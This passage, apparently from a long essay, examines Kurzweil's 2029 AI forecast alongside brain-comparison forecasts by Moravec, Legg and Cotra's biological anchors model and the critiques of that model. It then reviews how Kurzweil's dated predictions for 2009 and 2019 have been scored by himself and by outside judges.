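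Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. The complaint was fair but did not address the complexity brake. He answered that with a version of his genome argument from 1999. He argued that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome, which he said compresses to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of that relating to the brain, and that many ordinary software systems are more complicated. He concluded that the variation Allen and Greaves described must come from growth and learning, which a machine can also do.

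The argument shows that a short recipe can produce a brain, though not that the recipe is easy to read. Scientists have had the human genome since 2003 and still can't work out from it how a brain thinks. But Kurzweil's distinction between a simple design and the complicated result of learning describes language models well. The code that defines and trains one can be quite short, while the billions of connection strengths that training produces are hard to understand.

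Cannon (2011), another critic of Allen's article, came closer to what happened. He argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that engineers can model systems they don't understand. He had brain scans in mind, which was the wrong method, but researchers did later build capable systems without first understanding intelligence.

Allen and Greaves have so far been right about neuroscience. In the Edge talk, Kurzweil called it "a conservative scenario" that within 30 years, by about 2031, scientists would have a complete map of the human brain and mathematical models of how every region works. In 2025 a large team that included Allen's institute published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. But Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that software had to wait for this knowledge. The brittleness they described has also faded enough that an ordinary chatbot can explain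 the tightrope walker's sense of balance. Kurzweil's optimism about software has proved more accurate than their pessimism, largely because of the networks and the reading he proposed in 1999. The brain mapping that both sides spent most of their time arguing about has hardly contributed.

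## Other forecasts made by comparing computers with brains

Hans Moravec was already using this method in the 1970s to predict when machines would reach human level, and other forecasters have used versions of it since Kurzweil. Their predicted dates range from about 2010 to the 2050s. They disagreed about how much a developer would spend, how fast computing would improve, and whether to count the computing needed for training.

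### Moravec's dates

In 1974, Moravec put the brain's speed at 10^12 operations per second and noted that the price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade. He estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars, but nobody offered the money. By the end of the decade, he hoped for a suitable supercomputer in about 20 years if AI got as much effort as weapons research.

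His book *Mind Children* (1988) raised the estimate to 10^13 and predicted that, if computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The second machine costs a ten-thousandth as much, so he was assuming about 13 doublings in 20 years, or one every 18 months. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) raised the estimate again, to 10^14, but kept roughly the same date for a cheap machine because computers now seemed to be doubling in performance every 12 months.

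| Forecast | Brain's speed | Doubling time | When the hardware arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | about 18 months | before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 12 months | in the 2020s for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 12 months | about 2020 for $1,000 |

Moravec's date of 2010 in *Mind Children* was early because he assumed a large budget and a low estimate of the brain's speed. His budget of $10 million was 10,000 times Kurzweil's, and Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed was 2,000 times Moravec's. At a doubling every 18 months, the difference in budget accounts for about 20 years and the difference in brain speed for about 16. With Kurzweil's budget and brain estimate, Moravec's method would have given a date of about 2046.

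Moravec's 1998 forecast is oddly late by Kurzweil's figures. Kurzweil assumed that an ordinary $1,000 PC started at 150 million calculations per second, which at one doubling a year would have grown to 10^14 per second by about 2017. Moravec allowed until 2030, which requires a doubling only about every 20 months. Whether he meant to or not, he left room for the slowdown that made Kurzweil's hardware date too early.

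Moravec's hardware dates have therefore held up better. By his account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 into a $6 million machine that exceeded 10^13 operations per second, several years ahead of his 1988 forecast. Personal computers reached that speed two decades earlier than he had forecast. At the price of AMD's 2009 Radeon card, 10^13 FLOPS cost about $1,300, or less than $1,000 in 1988 money. The 1998 forecast has also come true if 8-bit connection calculations count, since $1,000 in 1999 dollars bought more than 10^14 of them per second at the end of 2025. But Moravec counted general-purpose computer instructions, and by that measure an ordinary $1,000 PC is still about 250 times too slow.

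Readers disagree about whether Moravec expected intelligence to arrive with the hardware. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict "strong AI" for about 2010, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributed the same date to Moravec in 2022. Moravec's defenders answer that the sentence about 2010 concerns only the price of a supercomputer. His other writing supports them. In the 1998 paper he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to make "one ersatz-human" when millions of real humans were available for less. His 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* predicted that robots with 10^14 instructions per second would start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. Moravec thus allowed about twenty years between cheap hardware and human-level intelligence, about twice as long as Kurzweil did.

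### Moravec's case that software follows hardware

Moravec had a better argument than Kurzweil for expecting software to improve along with hardware. He held that AI advances as fast as AI researchers get faster machines, and that this explained why the field had disappointed people. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers had less and less to spend on each one. They moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000, so their programs kept running at roughly a million instructions per second. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and drive long distances.

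The timing fits, though researchers also had better algorithms and more data by the 1990s. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published commentaries with the paper, and in one of them the economist Robin Hanson asked which researchers' computers mattered. He wrote that if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up greatly. The leading AI companies have since given supercomputers to a few researchers.

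Like Kurzweil, Moravec expected one machine to do the learning for many, and he suggested using factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own. That undermines his reason for ignoring supercomputers, because a $20 million machine that trains a program can produce any number of artificial humans, not just one. But he still based his dates on the price of a single robot's brain, as Kurzweil based his on a $1,000 computer.

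### Shane Legg and 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, has predicted for about 25 years that human-level AI will arrive in the second half of the 2020s. His forecast comes directly from Kurzweil's. He said in an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed it around 2001 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

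Legg took from the book the idea that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would make algorithms that can use a lot of both increasingly valuable, so people would work hard to find them, and that better algorithms would attract more investment in computing and data. He estimated that in the 2020s a machine would be able to train on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This method still compares machines with humans, but it doesn't need an estimate of the brain's speed, which is the least certain number in Kurzweil's calculation.

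If only words are counted, the crossing came slightly early. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained on 3.3 billion words, about ten times what a person hears or reads in 30 years. Counting sight and touch as well would make the date later, but nobody has a good way to measure them.

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a year-end blog post, turned the forecast into a probability distribution. The most likely year was 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90 percent confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. By then he thought that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years networks of the kind now called deep learning could do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI. He also expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 FLOPS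 by 2020. The fastest that year, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10^17, a little under half his figure.

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting, objected in the comments that to justify such a narrow range, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. He mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who strongly rejected Legg's estimate. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted they might be unrepresentative.

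Two years later he kept the same dates but also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve a range of simple problems. No single system fitted that description at the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022, with one network that could describe images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it didn't process sound.

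In the 2023 interview Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent and defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can. He proposed giving it a wide range of tests and then letting people look for ordinary mental tasks it fails. If they can't find any, he would accept that AGI has arrived. He has since called a very similar standard "minimal AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, this means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI", which includes feats such as inventing scientific theories or composing symphonies, would follow three to six years later.

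On 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His 2011 forecast implies a much lower chance. He described that distribution as log-normal, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, and anyone who had kept it and reached the end of 2026 without AGI would give 2027 only about a 15 percent chance. The rest of his confidence must come from what he has seen AI systems do. Legg's agreement with Kurzweil on the date isn't independent support for it, since he started from Kurzweil's book.

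### How biological anchors works

The most elaborate forecast of this kind is *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated when AI might change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She used the cost of training a machine that runs as fast as a brain, rather than the price of the machine itself, and gave probabilities for a range of dates instead of a single date.

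Cotra began with how much computing it would take to train such an AI using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several biological comparisons, or "anchors":

- The computing a brain does between birth and adulthood. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPS, that is about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised her central estimate to about 10^28, because a machine may learn much less efficiently than a child whose brain evolution has already shaped.
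- The computing done by every animal brain in the history of evolution. Tiny worms called nematodes account for nearly all of it, because there are so many of them.
- The training of a network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes.
- The training of a network that needs about as much computing to run as a brain does.

The last comparison depends heavily on how long the network must work before it can tell whether it is doing well:

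training compute = computing for one second of running × seconds per training example × number of examples

If the network learns from examples that last a second, training takes relatively little computation. Training on the same number of week-long examples takes 600,000 times as much, and on year-long examples 30 million times as much. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long examples. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, she divided 90 percent of the probability among all the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that every one of them is far too low.

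She then estimated how the requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and how much computing developers could buy as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. She got the date by comparing the two. Suppose developers in some future year can afford a training run of 10^30 FLOP, and there is a 20 percent chance that 10^30 or less is enough. The model then gives a 20 percent chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year. Someone would still have to build it, so it could arrive somewhat later.

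According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Kurzweil's date for passing the Turing test was before 2031, but he was forecasting a different event.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median earlier, to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short examples might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. The figures are rough. They imply a chance of nearly 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s and only 1 point a year in the 2040s, and it is hard to think of a reason for such a sudden drop.

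### The input that was most wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander reviewed the forecast using John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, which accounted for AI speeding up AI research and so moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of the results also apply to Cotra's original.

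The figures below show each quantity's expected and actual growth per year, as a multiple. Efficiency here means how much less computing a better algorithm needs for the same result. The expected growth in computing is the combined figure divided by the efficiency figure.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
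| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra, writing before the boom in data centers, came close on chip prices and spending. She did not account for developers also training models for longer. About three quarters of her total error, measured in doublings, came from algorithms.

Cotra had warned that she had studied this input least. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained image-recognition networks released from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet. The best network of 2019 needed a forty-fourth as much as AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built. Alexander thinks the real problem was the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had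 already found most of the savings, while there was still plenty to improve at the frontier. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the paper's rate is only a 1.7-fold improvement in efficiency a year.

Growth rates matter so much because the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI is so large. Alexander puts it at a factor of about a trillion, which would take nearly 22 years to cross at 3.6 times a year but under 12 at 10.7 times a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

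That agrees with many current forecasts, but it doesn't yet show that the repaired model works, because nobody has tested its other half, the estimate that the compute required with 2020 algorithms was a trillion times what GPT-3's training used. Only the human lifetime anchor has begun to be tested. If the faster growth continued through 2026, the largest training runs are now equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, some fifty times Cotra's central estimate for that anchor. AI has not yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so the lifetime estimate was probably too low, and she was right not to rely on it alone.

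Alexander is less convincing about the length of training examples. He rules out the version with examples lasting seconds because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 were completing some that take hours. But Cotra's version concerned how long each training example must be, not how long a task the trained system can handle. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is about as short as a training example can be, and they can still work on a problem for hours. This supports the short-example version, which Cotra had already begun to suspect was right in 2022.

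Critics had noticed some of these problems early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs, above all on Moore's law continuing, and mentioned in passing that little research supported its figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the safety organization Apollo Research, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model's forecast was too certain, because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range that included 3.0 times a year would have given early dates much more than a 10 percent chance.

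### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about the dangers of superhuman AI, thought that adjusting the inputs could not fix the method. His December 2021 essay is a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec in 1988 and later with Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky argues that we can learn almost nothing from the resources a brain uses about what an AI will use, because the two run different algorithms. He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts of electricity, but nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Knowing what the brain uses would help only if we also knew how efficient the AI's algorithm will be, and we won't know that until somebody is close to building it. Better ideas also keep reducing the amount of computing needed. In his view, the computing requirement is one of the last things anyone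 will learn about AGI, so it can't be the basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

The range of answers supports Yudkowsky. Moravec's 1988 figure and the biological anchors are both based on the human nervous system, but they led to dates four decades apart. Yudkowsky also thought that such forecasts tend to put AGI about 30 years away. In Alexander's paraphrase, another of them will still put it 30 years away when only two years are left. Kurzweil in 1999 and Cotra in 2020 both chose dates about 30 years ahead. But the pattern fits forecasters as a group better than individuals, since Kurzweil and Legg have each kept roughly the same date as it has drawn closer.

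Yudkowsky also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. He had made an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, though not entirely in earnest. His expectation of early AGI is separate from the claim that comparisons with brains are useless for predicting when AGI will arrive, since someone could accept that claim and still expect AGI in 2100.

Holden Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the weaknesses that critics had listed, but thought the critics had missed the report's purpose. He thought the report could set rough limits on when transformative AI might come without predicting the year. He argued that if developers can eventually afford enough computing to train a brain-sized network by brute force, a new method should only bring the date forward,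 so Cotra's later dates work as a loose upper limit.

The reply works as a defense of taking AI seriously in 2020, when many people thought human-level machines were centuries away, but it is weaker as a defense of the median. An upper limit gives no reason to think 2052 more likely than 2035, and readers would naturally take "50 percent by 2052" as a best guess. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky himself called the report the forecast he found most informative on the subject.

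Alexander answered differently in 2022, arguing that the model already includes new ideas as algorithmic progress. A computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, though this would take more computing power than the world contains, so every better Go program is just a more efficient way to do something already possible. He acknowledged how far this reasoning can be stretched, imagining a Victorian scientist who explains that one could reach space by standing a very long ship on its end and climbing it, and that rockets are merely a more efficient way to do the same thing.

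So far, progress has looked more like Alexander's first picture than his second. Alexander noted that by early 2026 no new approach had made the old measurements meaningless. The largest change was that models began to use more computing power to reason before answering, and he didn't think this was big enough to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had expected. Researchers can still express most improvements as a multiple of computing power, as Cotra had expected.

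Yet Cotra's date was wrong because she misjudged the efficiency of algorithms, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could know in advance. The model can also yield almost any date its user finds plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that when the report came out, he adjusted Cotra's inputs to match his own beliefs and got a median of around 2030. He got that date by judging the inputs better, with little help from the biological comparisons.

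Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since stopped basing its forecasts on the brain. Its model, updated in 2026, still forecasts growth in computing and algorithms, but it uses tests of AI systems to estimate how much computing is required. The evaluator METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, counted as the time people need to do them. The model extends the trend in that length to estimate how much computing would produce an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters no longer have to guess how a brain's efficiency compares with a machine's, but they still have to judge how long a task an automated coder must be able to finish, and their answer can move the date by years.

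## How his dated predictions have been scored

Besides the forecast for 2029, the 1999 book contains more than 250 smaller predictions for 2009 and 2019, on subjects from eyeglasses to warfare. Both dates have passed, and several people have marked the predictions right or wrong. Kurzweil gives himself a far higher score than anyone else does.

### Kurzweil's own score

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108. By his count 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He called 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. If the first two groups count as successes, he scored 94 percent.

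In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published that October, Kurzweil (2010) judged each prediction and gave his reasons. He now counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct (78 percent), 12 essentially correct (8 percent), 17 partially correct (12 percent) and 3 wrong (2 percent). The first two groups add up to the 86 percent that his admirers still quote. All 147 predictions concern 2009 and come from one book, although Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, has described them as the predictions Kurzweil made since the 1990s.

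Kurzweil deserves credit for many of his correct predictions. In 1999, when most personal computers were desktops and most people bought music on discs, he wrote that by 2009 people would mainly use portable computers, download music, films and books over wireless networks, and worry about the electronic trail they left behind.

Kurzweil marked three predictions wrong. He had predicted that people would dictate most of their text, that cars would steer themselves along highways fitted with sensors, and that a company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line, by which he meant Microsoft, would be worth more than $1 trillion. He pointed out that PetroChina, which was briefly worth that much in 2007, is also west of the Mississippi if one goes far enough, but he didn't count the prediction as correct.

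Other verdicts are generous:

- **Computers in the home.** He predicted more than a hundred in the average household. The estimate he cites is about 30. He added the 30 or more in a typical car and called the prediction essentially correct.
- **Video calls.** He predicted that phone calls would "routinely" include high-resolution moving images. He rated this correct while acknowledging that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calling.
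- **Idle computers on the Internet.** He predicted that people would combine them into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. He rated this correct too, although the most powerful such network he names, Folding@home, ran at less than a fifth of the brain figure.
- **The economy.** He predicted ten years of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", apart from occasional corrections, and rated it correct. His own table shows that American output per person, after inflation, was lower in 2009 than in 2005.

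Kurzweil's own ratings were also inconsistent. The book predicts in two places that people would create most text by speaking. He rated the prediction "partially correct" under computers and "wrong" under education.

Kurzweil also used evidence from after the deadline, such as Apple's iPad and FaceTime video calls, both from 2010. Some of his best results come from a field in which he was selling products. He rated nine of his ten predictions about disabilities correct, and for six of the nine he cites reading machines or software from companies he founded. Those products helped blind and dyslexic people, but predicting a device and then building it shows a different skill from forecasting.

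### What other judges found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published the first large outside assessment in 2013. He first marked ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 himself. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify the last. Since many of these judgments were subjective, he recruited nine volunteers and gave them a list of 172 statements to rate as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

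The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true 42 percent of the time and false or weakly false 46 percent. Only one volunteer rated all 172 statements, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the result. A second group, from a website that awarded points for good deeds, was harsher: its ratings were 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Armstrong thought this was a decent record for predictions made ten years ahead, but very far from Kurzweil's own opinion of it.

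In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He collected 3,078 ratings of 105 statements from 34 people, 24 of whom rated every statement. The raters included Daniel Kokotajlo, whose later AI forecasts the previous section describes, and Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI. Armstrong asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, because the pandemic had since changed how people worked and studied. About 50 percent of the ratings were false, 15 percent weakly false, 10 percent undecided, and 24 percent true or weakly true.

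Kurzweil's lowest score, 7 percent, came from the software engineer Dan Luu in a 2022 comparison of futurists. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking easy targets. He scored Kurzweil on the predictions that Diamandis's article had cited in support of the 86 percent figure. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business forecaster Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had written too vaguely to score, so Kurzweil deserves some credit for making predictions that people can check.

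| Judge | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not given |

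The rest of the ratings were "partially correct" in Kurzweil's tallies and "cannot decide" in Armstrong's.

Armstrong's results are the most useful because he used many judges and published their individual ratings. Luu worked alone from a different list, so his 7 percent isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

### Why the scores differ

Some of the gap between Kurzweil's score and that of Armstrong's volunteers is easy to measure. Kurzweil's 86 percent falls to 78 percent without credit for near misses. Armstrong also divided the text into 172 statements instead of 147. Even if all 25 extra statements were false and Kurzweil's verdicts on the rest were right, he would still score 115 out of 172, or 67 percent, without credit for near misses. Armstrong's first group gave him 42 percent. Undecided ratings explain at most half of the remaining gap, so much of it must come from judges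 who reached opposite verdicts on the same text.

Splitting Kurzweil's sentences into separate claims does not always hurt his score, because even one of his worst predictions contained a correct claim. He wrote of 2009, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and said drivers could relax once their cars had locked on to a highway's sensors. But he also said, correctly, that local roads would be "still predominantly conventional".

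Kurzweil treated the passage about intelligent roads as one prediction. No such highways existed in 2009, so he scored 0 out of 1. Armstrong listed the claim about intelligent roads separately from the claim that local roads would still be conventional. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 1 out of 2. Splitting the passage therefore raised its score from 0 to 50 percent. But local roads were already conventional in 1999, so the claim marked true predicted no change.

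John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, argued in IEEE Spectrum that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly impossible to disprove. In a 2005 talk, for example, Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, that was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, he was hardly predicting anything, because smartphones had already been on sale for years.

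Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil switches between strict and loose readings of his predictions. Kurzweil defended the one about displays in eyeglasses by its exact wording, since he had said only that people would use them, not that many would. But he wanted a loose reading of his prediction that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". In his review, he counts phones in shirt pockets and cites a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as further evidence.

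Kurzweil and Rennie sometimes drew different conclusions from similar figures. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. Rennie cited a market forecast that such chips would have only about 6 percent of the market outside computer memory by 2015, and concluded that they were still a niche product. Kurzweil cited a similar figure of 6 percent for one type of three-dimensional chip to support rating his prediction "correct".

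Rennie is right about how Kurzweil defends his predictions, but he overstates how vague the predictions are. Armstrong's volunteers in 2020 reached a verdict about 90 percent of the time, and they agreed with one another fairly well. On a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, the average standard deviation was 0.97, where 0 means perfect agreement and 2 means that half the judges chose 1 and half chose 5. Most of the statements were evidently clear enough to judge, and most of those about 2019 were false.

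**Near misses.** Kurzweil argues that a prediction a few years early should count because his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries. In a film he made about his ideas, an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. On that timeline, he would lose his bet with the software pioneer Mitch Kapor about the date, but he asks whose picture of the future would have been closer to the truth.

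That is a fair question about the Turing test, which many people doubted a machine would ever pass. It is less convincing for phones and chips, because few people doubted the technology and the prediction was mostly about the date. Kurzweil also says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, not because they don't work, and by that standard a product launched four years too early is a failure.

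All these tallies count a safe prediction the same as a bold one. Kurzweil earned a point for predicting that China would emerge as a powerful economic player, when it already had the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999. He earned others for predicting that household robots would not yet be fully accepted and that a satisfactory virtual sense of touch would not yet exist. In Luu's comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely predictions.

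Nobody has a good way to correct for this, because almost anything looks obvious once it has happened. A reader of Armstrong's first assessment suggested a partial remedy. Some judges would rate a prediction and others its opposite, without knowing the source. If the shares accepting each version add up to well over 100 percent, the wording is vague enough to fit any outcome. None of the assessments here used this check.

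### Results by subject

Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. In 2020 Armstrong's judges agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements, and they rated all five false. Three described phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eyes, people being unable to tell whether someone was really in the room, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The other two were about medical examinations and sex at a distance. Kurzweil expected that people would often prefer sex at a distance even when their partner was nearby.

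These five statements all depend on the same technology, so they are really one mistake counted five times. Removing them would raise the share of true and weakly true ratings only from 24 to about 25 percent.

Kurzweil had already made the same mistake in the 2009 chapter, though he scored the prediction in a way that hides it. He had predicted that virtual environments with "full visual realism" would replace online chat rooms. In the review he rated this correct, citing Skype video calls, conference systems and Second Life, an online world of cartoon-like figures. If he had judged it more strictly in 2010, he might have seen that the 2019 predictions were likely to fail.

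Kurzweil did best on predictions about society. The judges gave their best average score, 1.3, to the statement that the human underclass "continues as an issue". The next best score, 1.4, went to a prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made. Armstrong defends the underclass prediction because many people in 1999 expected technology to bring sweeping social improvements. But Kurzweil was predicting only that an old problem would persist, and his privacy prediction is much more specific and more impressive.

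Kurzweil predicted the general direction of hardware better than he predicted particular technologies. The judges were sharply divided (a standard deviation of 1.6) on his prediction that electronic memory would have "fully replaced" spinning disks by 2019. Phones and most new laptops had dropped disks by then, but data centers still used them in huge numbers, so Armstrong considers the prediction simply false. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotubes to be a common material for computer circuits, but chip makers still use silicon. The price of computing also fell too slowly to meet his 2019 figure, as described earlier.

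Kurzweil rated 20 of his predictions for 2009 partially correct or wrong, and at least seven of those involve computers that understand or produce speech. He was too optimistic about speech even though he had founded a speech-recognition company. Yet by 2019 phones could transcribe ordinary speech, translate conversations and read aloud in a nearly human voice. The technology improved greatly in the 2010s through neural networks, which he had expected to be in wide use by then. Someone who extrapolated from the speech and translation methods of 1999 would probably not have predicted these abilities.

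Kurzweil was much too optimistic about biology. The 2019 chapter puts life expectancy at more than a hundred years. The actual figure in 2019 was about 79 in the United States and 84 in Japan, one of the longest-lived countries. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year within a decade. Luu found that the gain at the time was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is little evidence of how much the longest lives can be extended. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for gaining more than a year every year to around 2029.

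Kurzweil expected medical progress to speed up because he thought medicine had become an information technology, like computing. The cost of reading a genome fell very quickly. But researchers still need years to find out whether a treatment helps people live longer, and faster computers shorten that wait only a little.

### Is he right but ten years early?

Some of Kurzweil's supporters argue that he predicts the right things about a decade too soon, so that his predictions for 2009 resemble what happened by 2019. Armstrong proposed testing this idea by scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029. He also proposed scoring them in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects, counting from 1999. The 2009 predictions would come true in 2019 under either explanation, but the dates for later predictions would differ. Events that he expected in 2029 would arrive around 2039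 if he is always ten years early, and around 2059 if everything takes twice as long.

Some individual predictions can already be checked.

| Prediction | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations per second | 2009 | 2009, with a graphics card | None |
| Supercomputer reaches the brain figure | 2009 | 2013 | 4 years |
| Trillion-dollar company in the region he named | 2009 | 2018, Amazon in Seattle | 9 years |
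| Portable machines show deaf people a live transcript of speech | 2009 | 2019, Google's free Live Transcribe app | 10 years |
| Cars drive themselves on highways | 2009 | 2025, Waymo's taxis for the general public | 16 years |
| $4,000 device reaches the brain figure | 2019 | About 2034 at recent rates | 15 years |
| Life expectancy passes 100 | 2019 | No country is close | Decades at least |

A few of these fit a ten-year delay very well. Microsoft, the company Kurzweil had in mind, passed $1 trillion in April 2019, almost exactly ten years late. But the delays range from none to many decades. At the rate of gain Luu reports for the United States, life expectancy would take about another century to reach 100. The "twice as long" version doesn't fit much better, since it can't explain predictions that came true on time or only four years late.

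The highway prediction was wrong about how the cars would be guided and where they would first drive, as well as about the date. Kurzweil expected sensors in the road to guide the cars, with long-distance routes converted first. Waymo put the sensors and computers in the car and began on city streets. Its driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, five years before they took ordinary passengers on freeways. A company that had spent the intervening years building sensors into highways would have gained nothing when self-driving cars arrived.

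Kurzweil mostly predicted that technologies would exist or be common, and technologies rarely disappear once people rely on them. As Armstrong noted, his score should therefore rise if he is given extra time. The same would be true of anyone who predicted a long list of plausible inventions, so a rising score is weak evidence of insight unless the delays are regular enough to predict.

A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Kurzweil wrote that most teaching and most meetings would be remote in 2019. Neither was that year, but both were for a while in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

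Nobody seems to have rescored either set of predictions since 2020 with a panel as large as Armstrong's, and Kurzweil doesn't appear to have published a review of his 2019 predictions like the one he wrote for 2009. A new panel would probably give the old statements about speech, translation and neural networks better marks than the judges of 2013 and 2020 did, but it would have little reason to change the marks for virtual touch, nanotube chips or life expectancy. The delays vary so much between subjects that nobody can safely correct his other dates by adding the supporters' ten years.

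## Where the 2029 prediction stands in December 2026

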